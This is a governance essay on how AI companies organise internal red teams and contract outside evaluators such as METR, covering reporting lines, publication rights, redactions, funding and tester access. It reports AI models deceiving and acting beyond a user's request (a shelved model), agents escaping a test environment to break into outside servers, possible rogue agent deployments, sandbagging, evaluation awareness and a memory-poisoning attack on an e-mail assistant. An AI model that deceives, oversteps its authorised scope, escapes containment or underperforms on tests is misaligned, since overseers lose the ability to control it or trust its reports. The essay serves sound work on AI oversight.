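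The argument for giving the function a route to the board is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information about the executives' own performance. Schuett argues that these directors need an independent ally inside the company, and that outside auditors cannot fully replace one because they may lack context and usually examine the company only at a single point in time. However, directors may not understand a technical finding, and a function that bypasses managers every month will lose their cooperation. Critics in other industries also complain that internal audit intervenes too late or sides with management. Regular meetings with the board, some without executives present, make raising a problem less dramatic.

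Rotating staff is meant to stop testers from becoming too familiar with the teams they test. A tester who has known the refund team for two years may accept explanations that a newcomer would question. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) gave members of its internal Safety Advisory Group one-year terms, which leadership could renew to keep some continuity. The drawback is that rotation loses skill. If six testers serve staggered two-year terms, three leave each year and the average member has only a year's experience. Rotation can also weaken incentives, since a tester who expects to join a product team next year may not want to annoy its manager now. Moving testers between products while keeping them in the challenge function largely avoids both problems.

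### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft has described its internal team in unusual detail. According to *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the AI Red Team began in 2018 by looking for security weaknesses in older kinds of machine learning. It later began testing for harms such as bias and dangerous advice. From 2021 it carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

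Several of the paper's eight lessons bear on how to staff such a team. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, so a company does not need to hire only machine-learning researchers. Automation lets testers test more broadly, and the team released its own open-source tool for this, PyRIT. But people still have to judge answers in specialist fields such as medicine, test in other languages and cultures, and decide whether a chatbot has responded well to a user in distress. One case study found an ordinary security flaw, an outdated component in an AI product that processed video. A team that tested only the model would have missed it, which is a reason to have AI red-teamers work closely with conventional security staff.

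Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that the work of securing an AI system is never finished, and recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, a method Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. The team's later *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports an attack on an e-mail assistant that stored information from messages in its memory. The attack succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, and in more than 80 per cent once the team had told the assistant to check its memory before replying. This is relevant to the retailer because strangers can also write to its refund agent.

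These publications cover competence well and the other two conditions less well. None of the eight lessons deals with whom the team reports to or whether it can delay a launch, and the case studies focus on the faults. Working in rounds with the builders gets problems fixed quickly, but it puts the team close to the first line, so Microsoft would still need someone else to judge whether the fixes were good enough.

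### What other developers disclose

Google DeepMind's technical reports on the Gemini models describe "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model's development team runs at important milestones. The group withholds its test questions from the developers and gives them only general findings, so they cannot train the model to pass. The results go to an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews releases.

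Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's safety methods and arguments could fail. In 2025 Anthropic published the stress-testing team's review of a company report on the risk of sabotage by its models, together with an outside review by METR. Readers can therefore see where employees disagree with their employer. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions.

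OpenAI has been more explicit about the chain of command. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations, and company leadership decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above both and has had the authority to delay a release since 2024. On paper, this comes closest to the three lines model, although the advisory group is part of management and cannot overrule it.

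Outsiders can read these arrangements without learning whether they work under pressure. Two events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 offer some evidence.

### A shelved model

On 28 September 2026, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

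OpenAI argues that its process worked. Internal tests found a problem before launch, and the company gave up a release it had expected to power ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it ships a model to users. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

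Sceptics can reply that OpenAI wrote the tests, set the pass threshold and judged the result, and that the public learned of the decision from a newspaper. A model that is worse than its predecessor on two safety measures is also an easier case than one that is slightly better but still dangerous. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that, at the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the company to keep its pause on new models until independent oversight existed. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

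The decision is still good evidence of influence, because a finding changed a costly plan. But it is a single case, and bank supervisors looked for a pattern of such cases.

### Three dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all done work that a challenge function would do. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its agents left a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the incident, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had earlier co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.

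OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say publicly what information was involved. It also sent staff a memo about the matter, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

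The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that colleagues were now guessing "where the line is". They denied being the source of a leak to a news site. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied. In their letter to OpenAI, the House Democrats asked the company to protect whistleblowers.

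Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including security details that would help an attacker, and employees who investigate an incident will handle many of them. It may also have applied a sensible policy in a way that frightened people who had done nothing wrong. Whatever the company's motive, the remaining staff will have fewer frank conversations with evaluators if they believe they could lose their jobs for it.

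A company can reduce this risk before any dispute begins by writing down what challenge staff may share with outside testers, naming a person to decide doubtful cases within a day, and recording the decisions. It can also require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone in the function. Similarly, professional standards for internal auditors already call for the board to approve the removal of the head of internal audit. A board may be slow to remove someone who has leaked secrets, so the company would need to be able to suspend that person's access at once.

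### Signs that the function lacks force

A director who wants to know whether a challenge function matters can start by comparing the dates of its reports with the dates of launches. If a retailer launched a refund agent on 3 November and the testers delivered their report on 20 November, the report could not have informed the launch. One late report may be bad luck, but if most are late, the testers are probably getting access too late or have no power to delay a launch. Some findings will always come after launch, because systems change and attackers learn, so the director should look at the faults that testers could have found earlier.

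The director can then ask for the last ten serious findings and what the company did about each, such as delaying a launch, removing a tool from an agent or keeping a clerk in place. A record with no changed decisions could mean that the builders are very good, but this becomes less likely as reviews accumulate. If each review had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding something that should change a decision, the chance of finding nothing would be about 11 per cent over ten reviews and about 1 per cent over twenty. The number of findings is a poor substitute for this record, because testers can raise the number by reporting trivial faults.

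It also helps to know who chose the tests. Builders know the system and should suggest some, but if they can also remove tests, they will tend to remove the ones they expect the system to fail, perhaps sincerely believing them unrealistic or out of scope. The director can compare the testers' first plan with the tests they ran and ask who removed each missing test and why.

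## Engaging outside experts: pay, conflicts of interest and the right to publish

Unlike members of an internal challenge function, outside testers don't work for the company they criticise, so the company influences them mainly through their contract. The contract settles what they may test, who pays them and what they may tell the public. The best time to negotiate it is before testing starts, when neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

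### Clause by clause

Suppose the retailer hires a small security firm to test its claim that a fraudster with one genuine order and 20 e-mails has less than a 2 per cent chance of redirecting a refund. The two sides have to agree on the scope: the version of the refund agent, the accounts the firm may use and the date when testing ends. The firm also needs written permission to attack the system, since its e-mails would otherwise look like attempted fraud. If the scope covers only the chat window, the firm won't examine the invoices that customers forward. The retailer could let the testers spend a fifth of their time on whatever they think is worth trying, in case it has unintentionally limited the scope to what the agent handles well.

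The fee should be due whatever the result. Few companies would openly offer a bonus for a clean report, but payment terms can create similar pressure that is easy to miss. If the retailer pays the last $20,000 only when it "accepts" the report, it can withhold the money until the firm softens the wording. Payment on delivery avoids this. A bounty for each fault encourages the firm to exaggerate, because it can earn more by reporting one fault as five.

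The retailer has good reasons to want confidentiality. The firm will see customers' addresses, and until the engineers fix the faults, its report could show others how to commit fraud. Testers can also be targets. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Confidentiality becomes a problem when it covers the findings or the contract, because readers cannot tell what the firm agreed to leave out.

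If the retailer owns everything the firm produces, the firm cannot try the same attack on the next client's agent, and it may have to hand over the transcripts that would prove its case in a dispute. It is sensible for the retailer to own its customers' data and for the firm to keep its methods and have the right to use the results for research.

Companies often ask to review a report before publication. If the review is for comment, the retailer can point out errors and details that would help a criminal, but the firm decides what to change. If it is for approval, the firm cannot publish until the retailer agrees. Even a retailer that never refuses can delay a report until it is of little use, for example by holding a warning about Christmas fraud until March. The contract could allow the firm to publish if it has heard nothing after, say, ten working days.

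A right to redact is weaker than a right of approval, because the rest of the report is still published. The difference depends on what the company may remove, for how long, and whether the tester may tell readers that something was removed. Suppose the firm discovers that the payment system doesn't check refunds below $40. The retailer could reasonably remove that figure until it has fixed the fault. It would have much less reason to remove the finding that 6 per cent of the simulated fraudsters succeeded.

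If the retailer can end the contract at any time, it can do so in response to a bad interim result. The firm should therefore keep the right to publish what it has already found if the contract is terminated, and to tell readers that the work ended early. The retailer should also promise not to sue the firm or close its accounts over findings made in good faith. But the retailer would still be free not to hire the firm again, and the prospect of losing the next job may influence testers more than the threat of a lawsuit. A three-year contract would reduce that pressure for a while.

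### OpenAI's approval clause

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under these terms, testers may use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

The definitions make these terms stricter than they first appear. Confidential information includes the tester's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. If a tester found a fault in a June snapshot and OpenAI repaired it before releasing a later version in July, the June outputs would still be confidential after the launch, although they are the evidence that the fault existed. Another excerpt is looser: it lifts most duties of confidence after two years, except for trade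 secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on versions that the public can already use.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy, and it points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such reviews. Those reports show that OpenAI approves some publications, but not what it refused or what testers decided not to submit. The contract excerpts do not limit refusals to confidentiality and accuracy or set a deadline for OpenAI to respond. OpenAI wrote them before it committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and its later contracts may differ.

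### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess companies as well as models. METR would judge the risk that each developer could lose control of its AI systems, then combine the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public information METR could disclose. METR used the approved material to write the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their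 comments.

The report was about "rogue deployments", meaning groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. The finding was unflattering, and under OpenAI's 2025 terms a company could have blocked its publication.

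But the companies kept considerable control. Any of them could withdraw for any reason until it approved the release of its information, and METR would not tell the public. A company that expected a damaging passage could therefore leave without harming its reputation, and readers could not tell whether any companies besides the four named participants had started. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

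The silent exit may have been necessary to get four competitors to join a process that nobody had tried before, but it would be harder to justify in a second round. A simple remedy is to publish the list of participants on the first day.

### Anthropic gives up its veto

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

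The older written terms were stricter. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had started under those terms. It covered a section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own account of the dangers its models pose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

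A little over two weeks later, METR published a much larger assessment that Anthropic could not veto, and this time Anthropic redacted a great deal. The most likely explanation is that the later team had worked with extensive internal data, while Jurkovic and colleagues had based a fairly light review on a single company document. A company has more to protect when evaluators see more, so a redaction clause can determine what the public learns from a deep review even if it hardly matters in a light one.

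| | OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company stop publication? | Yes, by withholding written approval | No, but it can withdraw silently before releasing its information | No |
| What can it remove? | Anything confidential, including the tester's own work product | Non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
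| Can the tester tell readers about removals? | The excerpts give no such right | Yes; METR did so only if it thought them highly relevant | Yes, and also whether its findings depended on them |
| Does the company pay? | OpenAI offers payment, which some testers decline | No fee, but free model use | No fee, but free model use |

### The redactions of November 2026

The large assessment examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staffed it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on computing, staffing and AI use. They started two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, so the assessment may not be a pure test of those terms,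 but it is the best one so far.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

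Readers can still examine part of the argument. The public evidence centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. An outsider would need more of the internal evidence to choose between these explanations.

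Readers have even less evidence for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent it, but Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers lose much more when a company withholds evidence that experts could reasonably disagree about than when it withholds a clear measurement that a trusted evaluator has summarised.

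The redactions did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR had read the private version and used its figures to calculate a 1.97-fold speed-up on one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR also thought the models had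 plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The public knows about this difference only because an outsider read both versions, but it still has to trust METR's reading of the underlying evidence.

### When is a redaction justified?

Anthropic's reason for secrecy is a serious one. If competitors could use details of its research to build more capable models sooner, publishing them might increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

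Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the report could not have been published without them. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that lawmakers could see the full version. A subpoena would bypass the contract but would not in itself make the evidence public.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that research on losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" a company's safety claims, and that evaluators should instead publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, six weeks before the Anthropic assessment came out. The essay gives three reasons. First, AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents. Second, scientists outside the companies, who gain less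 from rapid progress, can join the debate only if they see the evidence. Third, other experts need to follow an evaluator's reasoning to judge its competence, and this scrutiny also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

METR came closer to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. It published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as Cotra could, which nobody could claim of the Anthropic assessment.

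How much an evaluator can publish depends heavily on whether it must justify publishing or the company must justify removing material. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators such as METR must explain in advance why each piece of information they want to publish is closely connected to the risk they are studying. The contract could instead make the company explain each removal, perhaps to an arbitrator who has signed the same confidentiality agreement. An evaluator can also review the company's redactions and give an opinion on them, which is useful because most readers will never see the missing passages. METR (2025) did so for Anthropic's first sabotage report, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

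An expiry date would help too. Details of a training method may be worth protecting for a year, but probably not for ten. The retailer in the earlier example could publish the $40 figure once its engineers had fixed the payment system.

### Who pays the evaluator

Direct fees are the obvious way to pay outside experts. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in money, credits for using its models, or both, and says that no payment depends on the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should operate like established industries and that clients should generally pay them a fair market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company concerned.

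Fees allow evaluators to hire good people without relying on rich donors. The rule against contingent fees stops a company from buying a particular result, but evaluators may still worry about losing the next contract. If one developer supplies $2 million of an evaluator's $5 million budget, losing that client could force it to dismiss two-fifths of its staff. Evaluators could limit this pressure by publishing the share of their income that comes from their largest client.

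METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations, mostly from foundations and individuals, plus some income from a contract with the European AI Office, and it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Few evaluators could fund themselves this way, because a foundation may well pay to find out whether humanity could lose control of AI but is unlikely to pay for tests of a retailer's AI agent that handles refunds.

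An evaluator that takes no fee may still accept other support from developers. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for their models. In the Anthropic assessment, METR used them mostly to analyse data. Free tokens are much less corrupting than cash because they can't be used to pay salaries, but they save an evaluator money it would otherwise have to raise.

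With a pooled fund, developers would no longer pay their own evaluators directly. Suppose five developers each pay $4 million a year into a fund, and a board that none of them controls chooses who tests whom. A developer that disliked a report could not cancel the evaluator's next fee. All five could still reduce their contributions together, unless a law or a long contract fixed the amount. The board would also need protection from the same pressures that evaluators face. METR gets some of its money from pooled funds, but these contain gifts from donors rather than payments from developers.

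Investments create a closer tie than any of these. Someone who holds shares in a developer loses money if a critical report lowers the share price, and an evaluator that a developer has invested in may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Outside its contracts, Apollo Research turns down grants and investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test.

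Big consulting firms find it harder to avoid commercial ties with developers. Anthropic has engaged Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio. A consulting firm brings staff, auditing experience and an income that does not depend on AI evaluation. But if it earns money by helping clients adopt a developer's models, or has a joint investment with the developer, a damning report could hurt its sales. Such a firm should at least publish the value of its other business with the developer, and not tie its evaluators' pay to that business.

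### The open letter and AEF-1

On 18 September 2026, shortly after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the terms that would make such work credible. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

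- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and do not make any reward depend on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them reveal where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
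- Evaluators have protection against retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits, and funding that they can count on afterwards.
- Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

Anthropic's right to remove "any non-public information" is much broader than the signatories' list. But Anthropic might still have been able to remove much of the same evidence under the redaction rule, because a company could describe most details of how it trains its models as critical intellectual property. The time limit is more demanding, because the evidence would eventually become public.

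The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for evaluations, as one example of how to turn such conditions into rules. They name METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, among its early adopters. People from all three organisations signed the letter, and METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1 among the standards METR contributed to. Evaluators know first-hand what goes wrong in this work, but they also stand to gain from guaranteed funding and access.

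METR's pilot is one of the letter's examples of early adoption, although METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". If evaluators can follow AEF-1 while allowing companies to withdraw silently, a buyer should treat the standard as a minimum. The signatories want such conditions to be standardised, codified and enforced. In the meantime, a company can adopt any of them by writing it into a contract.

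### Does METR depend on goodwill?

Two days before the letter appeared, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered its title's question with "No". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed embedded evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objected that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

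Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as having a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

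Besides disclosing friendships, METR wrote in its account of the four-company pilot that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and METR's decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

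Leaving out weak or irrelevant claims is ordinary good editing. Avoiding comparisons between companies is harder to defend, because a customer or lawmaker may particularly want to know which one is the most careless.

METR has since publicly criticised a company it relies on for access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support it. METR found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review and a version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The dispute over the early-warning threshold followed in November.

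This is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR only tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. But METR agreed in both reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a model. A review whose conclusion threatened an important launch would be a better test of METR's independence.

Gyges has a strong case that METR depends on the developers it evaluates. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models or groups of models, and it wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. If Anthropic and OpenAI ended their cooperation, METR could test their models only after release and with much less information. Staffing is also limited. Two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks comes to about 27 weeks of one person's work, which is little time to understand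 a large company's research. The $71 million should help with staffing, but it does not give METR a right to continued access.

METR has not always sought the role that Amodei described. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Much of Gyges's criticism therefore applies to the comparison with bank supervisors. Bank supervisors can act against a bank if they find unsafe practices, and the bank cannot send them away. METR can only publish, and Anthropic decides how much of the evidence readers see.

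Social ties are the hardest part of the objection to address. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of these evaluators have studied, worked or lived with people who build the models. Applying accountants' independence rules would exclude some of the best evaluators. METR could apply those rules to individuals, by keeping anyone with a close friend or partner at Anthropic off the Anthropic team, and it could move out of the shared offices. Developers could also engage evaluators from other circles, as the open letter recommends. But an evaluator with few friends at a developer may have more business with it, so a buyer comparing METR with a consulting firm should ask each about its social and business ties.

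## How much access testers need

The contract also specifies what testers can see. The security firm testing the refund agent might get an ordinary customer account, or a desk beside the engineers and a copy of the payment logs. With more access, testers can check more of a company's claims, but they also become a bigger security risk.

### From the public product to the company's files

Anyone can test the public product. If the security firm's testers write to the refund agent as customers, they have the same access as an ordinary fraudster, so the test fairly shows whether one would succeed. It reveals much less about what the underlying model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the protections around a released model can hide its real abilities, and that limits on the number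 of requests can leave testers with too few results. Testing the public product creates almost no new security risk for the developer, but anyone else could already exploit any dangerous fault the testers find.

Some developers give testers an interface without the usual filters, often before launch. Suppose a retailer uses a model to handle payment requests sent by e-mail. Out of 100 fraudulent requests, a filter stops 95 and the model refuses the other 5. Testers who see only the whole system learn that no request succeeded. With the filter off, they might find that the model pays 40 of the 95, as it would if fraudsters learned to get past the filter. But the testers then have a list of e-mails that only the filter stops, and anyone who steals their login gets access to a less protected system.

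The model may still refuse a task it can do, which leaves testers unsure of its abilities. Using a helpful-only model removes most of that doubt. If it cannot work out how to split a $900 refund, even with good tools and many attempts, the ordinary version probably can't either. But this access creates a new risk, because testers could misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack.

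Reasoning traces help testers interpret a model's behaviour. If the refund agent turns down a fraudulent request, its trace might show that it noticed the changed payment destination, that it misread the order number and would have turned down anybody, or that it guessed it was in a test. This last possibility is called evaluation awareness, in which a model distinguishes tests from real use and adapts its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, says that much of what researchers know about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) comes from reading traces. It also warns that competition may push developers towards models that do not reason in readable text, which would deprive testers of this evidence. All four companies in the early-2026 pilot gave METR raw traces. The security worry is that a competitor could train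 its own model on leaked traces.

Testers can also ask for log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Suppose the refund agent must answer "pay" or "refuse", and it refuses a certain fraudulent e-mail in all 100 trials. Its chance of answering "pay" could still be 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent. Over 10,000 such e-mails, the retailer would make about 100 payments in the first case and probably none in the second. Log-probabilities can reveal the difference without 10,000 trials, at least when the decision depends on a single word. Outsiders can also use them to work out details of a model's size and design that the developer keeps secret.

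Testers with fine-tuning access can train the model further on examples they choose to find out how easily someone could train away its refusals, or whether it has abilities that prompting did not bring out, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can both fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters will learn about harmful abilities and weak points, and that this information would help an attacker if it leaked. A developer can reduce the risk by offering fine-tuning through an interface and keeping the model on its own servers.

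The deepest level of access covers the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the values it computes as it processes text. Testers can search the activations for signs that the model recognises a test even when its trace does not mention one. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access because a deceptive model that can recognise tests could appear harmless in all of them. Activations are still difficult to interpret, and a pattern that seems to show the model recognising a test may instead be a response to something else, such as an oddly formal e-mail. This level of access also carries the most serious security risk, because anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model permanently.

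Company documents and conversations with staff help testers understand the organisation around the model. Testers can compare internal test results with the published ones, see which safeguards are switched on, and ask why a worrying result never reached the board. At the retailer, a conversation might reveal that the clerk approves refunds without reading them, which testers could not discover by studying the model's weights. But testers may also learn the company's trade secrets and the layout of its defences. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

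### Two scales for access and assurance

A tester may have deep access to a model but almost no information about how the developer built it, or the reverse. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat model access, information about the model and time separately. They combine the first two into three access levels, which they believe correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the outputs, sometimes with reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as log-probabilities, and white-box access covers all the internals and fine-tuning. Most of the ladder's lower rungs, including the helpful-only model, therefore count as black-box access.

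| Level | What testers get | When it might be suitable | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | The developer makes the model slightly faster, and testers send last year's fraudulent e-mails again |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in ability | The new model can manage a dispute over several weeks, and testers get log-probabilities and the developer's own fraud tests |
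| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change in ability, or a launch that depends on the result | The model will run the whole payments department, and testers retrain it, study its activations and read the training records |

These access levels describe only what testers can reach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far a reader can trust the testers' conclusions. At the lower AALs, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. As the level rises, they rely less on the company's word and cover more of the company.

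Suppose the developer of the refund agent's model claims that none of the AI agents it uses internally has ever moved money without permission. Different audits of that claim might look like this:

- At AAL-1, the auditor tests one agent and reads the incident list that the developer supplies.
- At AAL-2, the auditor also interviews staff, inspects non-public records and asks which internal agents are missing from the list.
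- At AAL-3, the auditor might collect the payment records directly from the company's systems, so that nobody at the company can edit them first.
- At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception, such as a second group of agents that the developer had hidden.

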